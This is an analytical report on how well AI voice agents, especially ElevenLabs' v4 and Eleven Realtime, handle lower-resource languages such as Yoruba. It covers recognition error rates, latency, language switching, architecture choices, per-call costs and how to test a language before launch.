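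Related languages probably help with pronunciation. Qwen3-TTS officially supports ten languages, including Spanish and German but not Catalan or Dutch. When Clark and colleagues tested it on Catalan and Dutch, its error rates were 8.9% and 7.4%, close to those of human readers. In Polish, which it doesn't support either, it got 51% of the words wrong. But it also did well in Thai, which has no close relative among the ten, so its developers may have trained it on more languages than they list.

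Developers can also use linguists' documentation of a language alongside recordings. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) argues that small languages are often better documented, through pronunciation dictionaries, word lists and descriptions of dialects, than they are recorded. The researchers used such material to build a pronunciation dictionary for the model and an automatic check on its output, and report that this improved their Irish voice. That is encouraging for Maltese or Maori, which have good dictionaries, although someone has to do the work for each language.

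The other reading is that good averages hide many languages in which the speech is poor. Hebrew in S2 Pro is the clearest example, and Gemini's Yoruba and Shona are the most relevant to v4. Researchers test languages that have public recordings and a working recogniser, and developers have more training data for those same languages, so the untested ones are probably worse on average. Apart from Arabic, none of Clark and colleagues' 35 languages is African.

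A model's speech in a language can improve a great deal in a year and still not be good enough for a phone call. The progress in Thai and Vietnamese shows that ElevenLabs can get its model to speak clearly in languages it couldn't speak before. But Thai and Vietnamese each have tens of millions of speakers and a large supply of recorded speech, while Kamba has neither.

In the 23 tested languages other than Cantonese, a buyer can expect callers to understand the words v4 speaks. For the other 51 languages that v4 shares with v3, the results from Nepal and India are encouraging, but they are for v3 and cover only a few languages.

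For the 20 new languages without a test, any ranking is a guess. Asturian and Occitan are probably the safest because they have close relatives, though an Asturian would probably hear a Spanish accent. Lao can benefit from Thai in the same way. Zulu, Shona, Luganda and Kamba are related to Swahili, a large language, but unlike Swahili they have tones. Among the large languages, Yoruba and Igbo look riskiest because of their unwritten tones. Together they have about 75 million native speakers, so ElevenLabs has a good commercial reason to get them right. A test with a few dozen listeners in Lagos would show whether it has done so.

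## What else must work in a language before a voice agent can use it?

Eleven v4 can speak Yoruba, but a voice agent also has to understand what a Yoruba speaker says, notice when she has finished and work out the right answer. Understanding the caller is probably the weakest step in many of the 21 languages v4 added. In ten of them, the previous version of ElevenLabs' speech recognition got more than a quarter of the words wrong.

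Suppose the electricity supplier from the Kraków example expands to Nigeria, and a customer in Ibadan calls to ask in Yoruba why her March bill is so high.

### Turning her question into text

ElevenLabs groups the languages of that earlier recogniser, Scribe v2, by word error rate. The last column shows where v4's new languages fall.

| Word error rate, Scribe v2 | Languages | New v4 languages among them |
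| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% or less | 36 | none |
| 5–10% | 21 | Cantonese, Maltese, Odia |
| 10–20% | 18 | Asturian, Burmese, Maori, Occitan, Tajik, Uzbek |
| 25–50% | 18 | Amharic, Igbo, Kurdish, Lao, Luganda, Mongolian, Shona, Wolof, Yoruba, Zulu |

The ten languages in the bottom row have about 160 million native speakers, two fifths of the total for all 21. Fulah is on Scribe's language list but has no published error band, and Kamba has neither a listing nor a band. Scribe may still be able to transcribe Kamba, since the list also omits Yoruba, which does have a band. Scribe can also transcribe Khmer, Xhosa and Sinhala, which v4 doesn't support.

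Scribe v3, the current model for recorded audio, is better. ElevenLabs' *Speech to Text for Captions and Editable Transcripts* reports 27% fewer word errors than v2 and an average error rate of 12.4% over 102 languages. In the 58 languages that OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe also covers, v3 averages 5.5%. If both figures are simple averages from the same test, the other 44 languages must average

(102 × 12.4 − 58 × 5.5) / 44 ≈ 21.5%

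That figure is more relevant to the caller in Ibadan. If Yoruba improved by the same 27% as the average, its error rate would now be between 18% and 37%. ElevenLabs hasn't published new figures by language, and its documentation still shows the v2 bands.

A phone agent needs the live version, Scribe v3 Live. ElevenLabs reports its "semantic" word error rate, which presumably ignores mistakes that don't change the meaning, so it isn't comparable with the 12.4%. On that measure, v3 Live scored 4.8% over 75 languages, against 8.3% for Google's live model. No published comparison of v3 Live covers more languages, and the ones left out are probably harder.

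Recognisers can differ greatly in accuracy in the same language. When ElevenLabs launched the first Scribe in February 2025, its *Meet Scribe* said competing models often had error rates over 40% in Serbian, Cantonese and Malayalam. Scribe v2's error rate is below 10% in all three. The recogniser that Clark and colleagues used to transcribe human readers got 16.7% of Greek words wrong, while Scribe v2 is in the top accuracy band for Greek.

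Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, published on 1 December 2026, reports lower average error rates across 45 languages than Scribe v2 or Whisper large-v3, a widely used open recogniser from OpenAI. Mistral didn't include Scribe v3 in that comparison. Mistral's larger model is probably close to Scribe v3 in accuracy, because it matched Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2, which Scribe v3 beat by one percentage point in ElevenLabs' own test. Mistral's model covers 53 languages, so it is an alternative mainly for the better-resourced languages on v4's list.

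Transcription accuracy depends at least as much on the recording as on the recogniser. Software got only 6.6% of Yoruba words wrong in Guzmán and colleagues' Bible recordings, but someone reading scripture aloud is much easier to transcribe than a customer on a mobile phone next to a generator.

If the meaning of a question depends on three words and errors fall at random, a speech recognizer with an error rate of 30% gets all three right 34% of the time (0.7³). At an error rate of 5%, the figure is 86%. These figures are too pessimistic for easy questions, because a language model can correct "match" to "March" in "why is my match bill so high", but it can't correct a street name or an account number in the same way.

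A business can help the transcription model by giving it vocabulary in advance. Scribe v3 Live accepts up to 50 expected terms for a call, and ElevenLabs' *Transcription* also describes a library of up to 10,000 terms, which the model uses only when it detects a likely match. The supplier could load the names of its tariffs and of every district it serves.

### Noticing when she has finished

The simplest way to detect the end of a caller's turn is to wait for a fixed length of silence. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) gives about 500 milliseconds as the usual setting. The agent will interrupt a customer who pauses for longer than that to find her meter number.

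Newer turn detectors also use intonation and the words spoken so far. A caller who says "What is the balance on" clearly hasn't finished, however long the pause that follows. Scribe v3 Live and ElevenAgents both have this kind of turn prediction, but ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have published its accuracy in any language.

The accuracy of turn detection probably varies by language. Twilio warns that a wrong transcript or an unfamiliar accent can lead a detector to treat a finished turn as unfinished, and the agent then stays silent until a timer runs out. A Yoruba caller whose speech is transcribed incorrectly could therefore wait longer for a reply that is also more likely to be wrong.

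A detector that uses only sound doesn't need a transcript. SignalWire, which sells software for phone agents, combines one with checks on meaning. Its chief executive, Minessale, calls the sound-based part language-agnostic in *Latency Is a Sum, Not a Number*. That may be too optimistic for Yoruba. In many languages a falling pitch often marks the end of a statement, but in Yoruba a low pitch may be part of the word itself.

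A developer can set a longer silence limit instead, but this slows the agent down. SignalWire's agent took 1.46 seconds per turn on average when it waited up to 1,000 milliseconds for more speech, and 1.10 seconds when it waited up to 250. The two set-ups differed in one other setting, but Minessale attributes most of the gap to the silence limit.

### Finding the answer

The language model must then understand the transcript and reply in good Yoruba. On translated exam questions, leading models in 2025 scored nearly as well in Spanish as in English, but roughly 10 to 20 percentage points lower in Yoruba. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Those tests use correctly written questions, so the scores don't include any further loss from transcription errors.

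A voice agent also can't always use the best model. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Voice Agent Use Cases*, Kramer tested models on long conversations and found that those with perfect scores were too slow for voice. Developers therefore tend to choose smaller, faster models, which usually lose more accuracy in languages with little text to train on. A company that liked a chatbot's answers in Yoruba should check that its phone agent uses the same model.

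ElevenLabs plans to automate part of this choice with Interaction Engine, which it previewed at the New York Summit. Murphy describes it as using a cheap model for simple parts of a call and a stronger one for complex tasks. Calls in Yoruba may need the stronger model even for the simple parts.

To look up the bill, the language model has to call a tool that queries a database with the right account number and month. Small recognition errors matter most at this step. If the recogniser gets each digit right 98% of the time, a ten-digit account number is correct 82% of the time. At 95% per digit, that falls to 60%.

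In Yoruba, the recogniser has to handle both traditional number words and English digits. The traditional word for 16, "mẹ́rìndínlógún", means four less than twenty, and many Nigerians read out digits in English even when the rest of the sentence is Yoruba. The agent can read the number back for confirmation, which adds a turn, or the supplier can look up the customer by the phone number she is calling from.

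Finally the text-to-speech model has to pronounce the reply with the right tones.

### How the errors combine

Suppose recognition succeeds in 98% of turns, the language model and its tools in 97%, and speech in 99%. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the whole turn succeeds with probability

0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 94%

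With 85%, 88% and 95%, the result is 71%. These rates are invented for illustration. The table extends them to a five-turn call and shows the effect of improving the weaker agent at only one step.

| | Recognition | Language model and tools | Speech | One turn | Five turns in a row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-resourced language | 98% | 97% | 99% | 94% | 74% |
| Lower-resource language | 85% | 88% | 95% | 71% | 18% |
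| The same, with better speech | 85% | 88% | 99% | 74% | 22% |
| The same, with better recognition | 98% | 88% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

A better voice raises the success rate of a turn by 3 percentage points, while better recognition raises it by 11. If the assumed rates are roughly right, a supplier that upgrades its agent to v4 without checking the recogniser is overlooking the step where improvement would help more.

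Independence is a strong assumption because failures often coincide, as when the same customer has a strong accent and an unusual question. The lower-resource turn succeeds 85% of the time if failures coincide as much as possible, and 68% if they never do. The five-turn figures depend even more on this assumption, because a caller whom the agent misunderstands once is likely to have trouble again, while other callers have none. The agent can also save some calls in which something goes wrong by asking the customer to repeat herself, though many people will put up with that only once or twice.

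### Where the waiting time goes

Staniszewski and Dabkowski give v4 Turbo a median inference latency of about 100 milliseconds and a median time to first speech of about 150 milliseconds. Inference latency normally counts only the model's computing time before it has audio to send. Time to first speech runs until the listener hears a word, so it includes any silence at the start of the audio. It may also include network time, depending on how ElevenLabs measured it.

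Silence at the start of the audio can change which system is fastest. In July 2026, before v4 came out, Minessale timed eleven text-to-speech systems. Microsoft's Azure sent its first data after 107 milliseconds, but the audio began with 240 milliseconds of silence, so a listener waited 347 milliseconds to hear speech. ElevenLabs took 183 milliseconds to send its first data but added only 20 milliseconds of silence, and its total of 203 was the shortest in the test. When the connection stayed open between sentences, Inworld was faster, at 133 milliseconds against 221 for ElevenLabs. Minessale ran three trials per system from one location, so the small differences mean little.

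Either way, speech is a minor part of the delay. Twilio's targets for a new cascaded agent, from November 2025, run from the moment the caller stops speaking to the moment she hears the reply:

| Part of the delay | Target | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech recognition, including detecting the end of the turn | 350 ms | 31% |
| Language model, until its first piece of text | 375 ms | 34% |
| Text-to-speech, until its first data | 100 ms | 9% |
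| Phone network, buffers and links between services | 290 ms | 26% |
| Total | 1,115 ms | 100% |

Even if text-to-speech took no time, the customer would still wait about a second. Staniszewski and Dabkowski point out that v4 Turbo can respond faster than the average pause between two people talking. This is true of the text-to-speech step, but not of the whole agent. Minessale cites a 2009 study of ten languages in which the most common gap between speakers was under 200 milliseconds. People do this by predicting when a sentence will end and preparing their answer while the other person is still speaking.

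A good agent gains time in a similar way, by recognizing speech while the caller is still talking. It can even start preparing a reply before it is certain that she has stopped, and discard it if she continues.

The choice of language model can add more delay than any other choice. Most agents wait for a complete phrase before sending text to the speech model, because a fragment is hard to pronounce with the right rhythm. The fastest model in Minessale's test finished its first phrase after 251 milliseconds. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano took more than five seconds because it reasons before it answers.

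The delay is probably longer in lower-resource languages, because most language models split Yoruba or Amharic into more word pieces per sentence than English. One model in the test, gpt-4.1-mini, took 570 milliseconds to get from its first word piece to the end of a phrase in English. If a Yoruba phrase took twice as many pieces, the customer would wait more than half a second longer, which is several times v4 Turbo's inference latency.

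### Detecting and switching languages

In ElevenAgents, the language model is instructed to call a tool named language detection when the caller speaks another language or asks for one. The tool changes the language and voice of the agent's replies. It is off by default, but ElevenLabs recommends turning it on and enabling every language where possible.

LiveKit's *Build a multilingual voice agent that automatically switches languages* shows the same idea with parts from several companies. Deepgram's recogniser transcribes the caller, and when the language changes, the agent changes a setting in Rime's text-to-speech model so that it replies in a native-sounding voice. In late 2025 ElevenLabs also advised businesses to pick a separate voice for each language. If v4's native accents work as promised, one voice could speak all the languages, and a caller who switched from English to Yoruba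 would still hear the same voice.

Language detection can trigger an unwanted switch or miss a necessary one. ElevenLabs warns that background speech, such as from a television, or an unusual accent can cause an unwanted switch. Similar languages are also likely to cause errors. An Asturian speaker's first few words may be indistinguishable from Spanish, and "no" on its own could be English, Spanish or Italian.

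One setting keeps the agent in its current language for the rest of the call unless it switches within the caller's first two turns. After an early switch, it can still change language again to correct a mistake. This protects long calls from switches triggered by stray voices, but it can also block a switch the caller needs. A customer in Ibadan who hears an English greeting may answer in English out of politeness, give her name, and move to Yoruba only when she has to explain her problem, by which time the agent can no longer switch.

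Code-switching causes more trouble because there is no single right way to handle it. "Mo fẹ́ check balance mi" (I want to check my balance) is a Yoruba sentence with two English words in it. A recogniser that expects only Yoruba may replace "check balance" with Yoruba words that sound similar. An agent that treats the English words as a change of language may reply in English, which the customer didn't ask for.

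For the first problem, ElevenLabs offers a multilingual mode in Scribe v3 Live. It can transcribe callers who change language mid-sentence, writing each language in its usual script without translating it. The second problem is up to the developer, who can edit the switching tool's description and tell the language model to ignore isolated English words. ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have published error rates for mixed speech, so a Nigerian or Filipino business will need to test accuracy with recordings of its own callers.

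### Eleven Realtime

Eleven Realtime, the pre-tuned cascade of 20 October 2026, runs the whole chain under one model name. The developer only supplies instructions and picks one of more than 17,000 voices. Kim recommends Mini for assistants and characters, and Max for customer support and other work with many steps. Developers who already use OpenAI's Realtime API can often try either by changing the address and model name in their code.

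Kim reports these results from Artificial Analysis:

| Test | Max | Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Big Bench Audio (spoken reasoning questions) | 98.8% | 75.9% |
| Average time until it starts speaking, same questions | 0.57 s | 0.62 s |
| Full-Duplex-Bench (pauses, interruptions, turn-taking) | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| Speech Agent Arena score (blind human preference) | 998 | 988 |
| Tool tasks completed | 87.1% | 60.3% |

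The tool result matters most to the electricity supplier, whose agent has to look up bills. Mini fails two tasks in five, so it is a poor choice for that job, even though listeners hardly noticed the difference between it and Max. Max's 10-point lead means it should win only about 51% of comparisons, if the Arena uses the usual Elo scale.

Kim doesn't name the language of any of these tests, but the evidence points to English. Big Bench Audio's 1,000 questions come from an English collection of logic and counting puzzles, according to Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio*. Three of its four categories have only two possible answers, so guessing would score at least 37%, which makes Mini's 75.9% less impressive. According to Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音基准测试方法论*, 23 synthetic voices read the questions. Clean synthetic English is about the easiest input for a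 recogniser, so Max's 98.8% mostly reflects its language model.

The tool figures seem to come from the Speech Agent Arena, where people talk to agents live. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Overview* says that to pass a task, an agent must make every required tool call with the correct details and take no unintended final action. The standard ElevenLabs agent in the July version of Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* used the voice model Flash v2, which ElevenLabs lists as English only, so the conversations were almost certainly in English.

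Even there, Max probably wasn't the best. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that the top system had completed 94.7% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 High had completed 91.5%, though the tasks may have changed by October.

Noise and accents also make a large difference. BestHub's *First End‑to‑End Voice Agent Benchmark Shows Grok Leads* summarises τ-Voice, an earlier Artificial Analysis test of 278 customer service tasks with simulated accents, background noise and lost audio. The best agent in May completed 52.1% of the tasks, and newer agents probably do better. The test's successor has new tasks, and its scores aren't comparable with τ-Voice's. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the newer test as English only, with callers whose voices come from Eleven v3.

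A buyer can't tell from these results how well Realtime handles a call in Yoruba, or even in Polish. The claim of more than 90 languages and the 87.1% figure appear in the same announcement, but there is no evidence that the figure applies across all those languages.

### A chain of models or a single network?

Companies that sell fused models, which take in audio and put out audio directly, argue that a chain has too many parts. HKU SPACE's *Building real-time voice assistants with Amazon Nova Sonic compared to cascading architectures* argues for Amazon's model because each component in a chain needs its own computing resources, monitoring and maintenance, which become harder to manage as the number of calls grows. Fused models are also good at tone. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* says GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while solving a problem and sympathetically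 to a frustrated caller. Developers can choose how long it reasons before it answers.

The speed argument for fused models, that every handoff in a chain takes time, is weaker than it used to be. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 to 2.33 seconds to start speaking, depending on how much it reasoned. Eleven Realtime Max took about half the lower figure, although a phone network would add delay to both.

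Defenders of cascades argue that models reason better in text than in speech. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-4o on the Big Bench Audio questions, it got 92% right in writing but only 66% when it took in and produced speech directly. That result is old, and OpenAI says GPT-Realtime-2 scores well above its predecessor on the same questions. A cascade avoids the problem because its language model works only with text, and a developer can replace that model when a better one comes out.

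The ability to replace parts matters even more for a lower-resource language. If a university in Nigeria builds a better Yoruba recogniser, the supplier can add it to a cascade and keep everything else, which isn't possible with a fused model. Training a fused model on more Yoruba is also harder because it ideally needs recorded conversations, while the parts of a cascade can be trained separately on transcribed speech and ordinary text. Eleven Realtime lacks some of this advantage because ElevenLabs has already chosen the parts. A business that needs a special recogniser would have to assemble its own agent.

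Yoruba also provides one of the better arguments for a fused model. A caller who says "ọkọ̀" (vehicle) makes the tone clear, but a recogniser that leaves out tone marks writes "ọkọ", which can also mean "husband", and the language model has to work out which she means. A fused model receives the tone along with the word. It could also help with dialects that people speak every day but rarely write. It is unclear whether current fused models have learned enough Yoruba to use the tone.

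ElevenLabs describes a hybrid in which the recogniser would pass features such as pronunciation and emotion directly to the language model as numbers, while the text-to-speech model would stay separate. But the supplier could no longer read everything the recogniser sent to the language model, and replacing the language model would be difficult.

A company can compare the designs in its own language by having native speakers make the same calls to each agent and counting the completed tasks. The test needs a fair number of calls, because with 50 per agent and a success rate around 70%, chance alone can move each agent's result by about 13 percentage points either way.

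## How do companies serve callers in many languages, and at what cost?

At late-2026 list prices, 10,000 four-minute calls with a voice agent cost roughly $560 to $4,100, before phone charges. ElevenLabs charges the same for Yoruba as for English. The bigger expense in a new language is often testing the agent, because that takes native speakers' time.

Companies publish little about how their agents perform in each language. Murphy names Yahoo, Westgate and the Dutch telecoms company KPN as users of ElevenAgents, but gives no call volumes or results for them. The figures that do exist mostly come from the company that sells or runs the agent.

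### A farm advice line in Kenya

Farmer.AI answers Kenyan farmers' questions by phone or text message, in English and Swahili. A farmer can ask about the weather, crop prices or the soil at her location. The agent can search the web, a library of farming documents and a database of African soils.

Gooey.AI's *Voice-based Farmer.AI* reports more than 1,800 farmers, 17,000 messages and 6,700 positive feedback responses. That is about nine messages per farmer, so people seem to use the service for more than a single question. But Gooey.AI built the service, and it doesn't report how many responses were negative. It also doesn't separate calls from texts, or Swahili from English, so we can't tell from these totals whether Swahili-speaking callers have a much worse time than people texting in English.

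Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash writes Farmer.AI's answers. Gooey.AI doesn't seem to have said which speech models Farmer.AI uses, so the service isn't evidence for or against ElevenLabs. Farmer.AI serves two languages, though Gooey.AI's general text-to-speech menu offers hundreds. That menu looks a lot like the language list for Massively Multilingual Speech, an open model from Meta that covers more than 1,100 languages.

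Gooey.AI lists a price of $0.09 a run. If a run is one message and its answer, the 17,000 messages cost about $1,530, or 85 cents per farmer. A call with ten exchanges would then cost 90 cents, nearly three times what ElevenLabs charges for four minutes of Eleven Realtime before language-model fees. The comparison is rough because Gooey.AI's price also covers the searches.

### Two companies that brought people back

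In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts, saying a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. The bank apologised in August and dropped the cuts. Most of the callers presumably spoke English, the language voice agents handle best.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, used written chat instead of voice, but in many more languages. It said in February 2024 that its assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two thirds of all its customer service chats, and could communicate in more than 35 languages. By May 2025 Klarna was hiring people for customer service again, and its chief executive admitted that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna didn't publish results by language, so outsiders can't tell whether quality varied between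 them.

Both companies first reported how much work the software had taken off their staff. That is a poor measure of success, because it also rises when callers give up. Unless a company checks whether callers phone again, it cannot tell a Yoruba speaker who hung up in frustration from one whose problem the software solved.

### Why ElevenLabs is buying a Japanese lab

Salesforce's voice product mostly uses ElevenLabs' v3 Conversational, but its Japanese conversations run on Koto, a model from the Tokyo lab Kotoba. ElevenLabs reported this when it announced the purchase. Japanese is on v3's list of supported languages, so Salesforce could presumably have used ElevenLabs for Japanese too. The most likely reason it chose Koto is better Japanese, but Salesforce's investment arm has backed both companies, and Salesforce may have had other reasons.

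Noriyuki Kojima and Jungo Kasai founded Kotoba in 2023. Koto covers speech recognition and simultaneous interpretation as well as text-to-speech, so buying the company would also give ElevenLabs a better way to understand Japanese callers. ElevenLabs hasn't given a price. It expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026 if regulators approve.

Pronunciation was probably not the main problem. When software transcribed v4's spoken Japanese in Fish Audio's test, it got only 3.7% of the characters wrong. Conversation is harder, partly because Japanese speakers leave so much out, sometimes including the subject or object, as ElevenLabs points out. A customer might tell her electricity supplier "Kaiyaku shitai n desu ga", which is roughly "want to cancel, but...". She hasn't said what she wants to cancel. Ending on "but" is a polite way of asking for help, so an agent that waits for the rest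 of the sentence will leave her in silence.

Instructions written for another country can also be wrong for Japan. ElevenLabs notes that apologies are common there and carry little liability. If a company tells its English-language agent never to apologise, in case that sounds like admitting fault, the same instruction will make its Japanese agent seem rude.

Staniszewski said of the purchase that language and social norms need to shape the technology "from the very start". ElevenLabs had released v4, with its new architecture, only seven weeks earlier. If he is right, ElevenLabs may have to wait for a later model to use some of Kotoba's knowledge, though better recognition and instructions could help sooner.

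ElevenLabs also plans to hire local sales leaders and keep investing in infrastructure in Japan. It had listed Japanese as a supported language since August 2023, more than three years before it bought a team that specialises in the language. In October 2026 it also announced launches in Singapore and the Netherlands. It had listed Dutch since 2023 as well.

### Google, OpenAI, open models and specialists

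*Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced Google's latest speech models on 2 December. Gemini 4 Live holds conversations, and Gemini 4 Live Translate interprets between languages. They offer more than 2,000 voices. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live And Live Translate* reports support for more than 70 languages and responses over three times faster.

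Google lists fewer languages than ElevenLabs, but the totals are a poor guide to which is better in a given language. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Eleven v3 in India but did badly in Yoruba. It is too early for outside tests to show much about the new models.

The electricity supplier could instead keep its existing staff and use Live Translate to interpret between a Polish-speaking employee and a Yoruba-speaking customer. A person would then handle the unusual questions. Google lists the previous version, Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, at about $0.037 a minute, so interpreting 10,000 four-minute calls would cost about $1,470 on top of the employees' wages. But the software still has to recognise the customer's Yoruba, which is the step most likely to fail, and the employee can't notice a fluent mistranslation.

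OpenAI is a reasonable choice mainly for widely spoken languages. Its GPT-Transcribe speech recogniser covers 58 languages, and most of the published evidence on its voice agents is in English. In that evidence, the agents perform well and are better than Eleven Realtime at completing tasks, so OpenAI is worth trying for a company with callers in English and Spanish.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cover the most languages. OmniVoice supports more than 600, with published error rates for many of them. A company that runs one of these models pays for computing time rather than per character. At $2 an hour, for example, renting a graphics processor for a 30-day month costs $1,440, which would pay for 36,000 minutes of v4 Turbo. If the company handles 10,000 four-minute calls that month, the agent speaks for perhaps 20,000 minutes, so a dedicated processor costs more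 than v4 Turbo. Small models such as Piper need much less hardware. Some licences, such as the one for the original F5-TTS weights, don't allow commercial use.

A regional specialist may support fewer languages but handle them better. On 3 November, Whitehead (2026) reported in *AethexAI Adds 25+ African Languages to Voice Agents With Kora 2.0* that AethexAI had added more than 25 languages and dialects to its voice agents, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. For a supplier in Nigeria, those three matter far more than the rest of v4's list. Counting dialects separately suggests some attention to how people talk, but it makes the total harder to compare with ElevenLabs' 95. A buyer should run the same test on Kora and v4, since a local agent isn't necessarily a good one.

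### What 10,000 calls cost

ElevenLabs' *Flexible pricing for your needs* lists Eleven Realtime at $0.08 a minute plus language-model fees. Ten thousand four-minute calls would cost $3,200 before those fees.

On the same price list, the $990-a-month Business plan includes roughly 11,794 minutes of Realtime Mini or 9,714 of Max, based on typical use. That works out at 8.4 cents a minute for Mini and 10.2 cents for Max, including an estimated 0.4 and 2.2 cents in language-model fees. The 10,000 calls would therefore cost about $3,360 with Mini and $4,080 with Max. Max is probably worth the extra $720, because Mini completed only 60% of tasks in Artificial Analysis' test.

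These fees depend on the language, because language model providers charge by the token, or word piece. If Yoruba needed twice as many tokens as English throughout, Max's fee would double and the total would rise to about $4,950. In practice the increase would be smaller, since the developer can leave the agent's instructions in English.

A company can also buy the parts of a voice agent separately. ElevenLabs charges $0.22 an hour for live speech recognition and $0.04 per 1,000 characters (about one minute of speech) for v4 Turbo. If the agent speaks for half of each call, 40,000 minutes of calls cost $147 for recognition and $800 for speech.

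The language model costs extra. If each call has ten exchanges, and the model reads 3,000 tokens of instructions and conversation and writes 60 tokens in each, Gemini 3.8 Flash would add about $250 at the introductory prices in Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. Those prices double on 1 January 2027, which would raise the fee to about $500.

Gemini 4 Live reportedly costs $0.023 a minute, the same as Google's listed rate for an older model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ($0.005 for a minute of incoming audio plus $0.018 for a minute of outgoing audio). At that rate, 40,000 minutes would cost $920 if the agent talked for the whole call, or $560 if it talked for half. For some earlier live models, Google has also charged again at each turn for everything said so far. If it did the same here, ten turns per call would raise the total to about $1,350.

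| Set-up | Approximate cost of 10,000 four-minute calls |
| --- | --- |
| Eleven Realtime Max | $4,080 |
| Eleven Realtime Mini | $3,360 |
| ElevenLabs speech models with Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1,200, or $1,450 from January |
| Gemini 4 Live | $560–1,350 |

None of these totals includes phone charges. The third also leaves out the servers and engineers needed to connect the parts and handle interruptions. ElevenLabs does that work for Realtime customers, which may be worth the extra $2,000 or so to a small company but probably not to one with a million calls a month.

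Busy periods can cost more because ElevenLabs charges double, $0.16 a minute, for calls above a plan's limit on simultaneous calls. The Business plan's limit is 40. If 10,000 calls are spread over 22 ten-hour working days, they average only three at a time. But a power cut could bring 200 calls at once, and the supplier would pay double for 160 of them.

Upgrading speech recognition costs little. LiveKit lists AssemblyAI's multilingual live recogniser at $0.0025 a minute and OpenAI's GPT-Live Transcribe at $0.017. Even the OpenAI model would add only about 5 cents to a four-minute call compared with ElevenLabs' own recogniser. That would be well worth paying if the model understood Yoruba noticeably better, but someone would have to test whether it does.

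The price of a model also depends on who sells it. In June 2026 LiveKit listed ElevenLabs' Flash v2.5 at $150 per million characters on its cheaper plans and $60 on its Scale plan. ElevenLabs now sells the same model directly for $40, the same price as v4 Turbo. Part of the difference may be due to timing, because prices have fallen fast. ElevenLabs had earlier cut the price of Flash from $110 to $50 per million characters on one plan, and the price of its agents from $0.10 to $0.08 a minute.

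At $0.08 a minute, an hour of conversation with an AI agent costs $4.80. That is far less than an hour of a call-centre worker's time costs in Spain and probably more than it costs in Nigeria, though workers are also paid for time spent waiting for calls. Many of v4's new languages are spoken mostly in countries with low wages, where an AI agent saves less money per call and is also more likely to misunderstand the caller.

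### Paying by the character

ElevenLabs' standard v4 model costs $0.08 per 1,000 characters, twice as much as v4 Turbo. The company equates 1,000 characters with about a minute of speech, which is roughly right for English. In Chinese, one character stands for a whole syllable, so a minute of speech contains far fewer characters. The character counts below are rough estimates for unhurried speech.

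| Language | Characters per minute | v4 | v4 Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 900 | $0.072 | $0.036 |
| Korean | 400 | $0.032 | $0.016 |
| Japanese | 350 | $0.028 | $0.014 |
| Mandarin | 270 | $0.022 | $0.011 |

Generating 20,000 minutes of speech with v4 Turbo would cost about $720 in English and $220 in Mandarin. This difference would affect a publisher recording audiobooks in both languages, but not a company using Eleven Realtime, which is billed by the minute.

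The way a developer writes the text also changes the price. "240" has three characters, but the Polish spelling, "dwieście czterdzieści", has 21. Spelling out numbers is still a good idea if the model misreads them, because it adds well under a tenth of a cent. Adding Arabic vowel marks can double the length of a word, from three characters in "كتب" to six in "كَتَبَ", if the supplier counts each mark.

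Suppliers may charge for characters the listener never hears. Google Cloud counts spaces, line breaks and nearly all formatting tags, according to its *Text-to-Speech pricing*. If ElevenLabs counts its delivery tags in the same way, putting "reassuringly" in square brackets before every reply would add about $56 to the cost of 10,000 calls with ten replies each. A customer can check by comparing the charges for a short text with and without a tag.

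### Testing one language before launch

A buyer should test each language separately, with the agent set up as customers will use it. For Yoruba, the electricity supplier could start with about 200 calls its staff have already handled, provided it has permission to use them. A Yoruba speaker writes down what each customer said, and the supplier compares this with the recogniser's transcript. It should count mistakes in names, months, amounts and account numbers separately, because those are the ones that lead to wrong answers.

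Next, 20 or 30 native speakers listen to about 100 lines that the agent will say, including prices, dates, street names and an apology. They should listen over a phone, because many phone lines remove high frequencies, which makes sounds such as "s" and "f" harder to tell apart. The listeners should include older people and people from outside Lagos. A panel of the supplier's own office staff would probably be too forgiving.

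For each line, the listeners write down any amount or date they heard, then say whether they would accept this voice from their electricity supplier. The supplier can use the written answers to find wrong tones or misread numbers, and the second question to find a voice that is clear but sounds foreign or rude. If the supplier also mixes in the same lines read by an employee, it can compare the answers for the two voices.

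The listeners then call the agent with a task, such as asking why a bill went up or reporting a broken meter. They should use their own words, since a script in careful Yoruba would miss the English that people mix in. Some should call from a noisy street or pause to look for an account number. The supplier counts how many callers got the right result and compares this with the results for the same tasks in English.

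Serious mistakes, such as quoting the wrong amount, need more calls, because they are rare and one is enough to harm a customer. If the true rate of such mistakes is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent calls is

(1 − p)^n

An agent that gives the wrong amount in about 3% of calls still has a 5% chance of handling 100 test calls without an error. So after 100 perfect calls, it could still be giving a wrong amount to 300 customers in every 10,000 calls. After 300 perfect calls, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1%. For anything that moves money, the supplier would do better to have the agent take the amount directly from the database and read it back.

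The transfer to a human needs its own test in Yoruba. A customer who says "Mo fẹ́ bá ènìyàn sọ̀rọ̀" (I want to talk to a person) should reach one, and so should anyone the agent has misunderstood twice. A keypad option is a useful backup because it works even if speech recognition fails. The employee who takes over should see a summary of the call so the customer doesn't have to start again.

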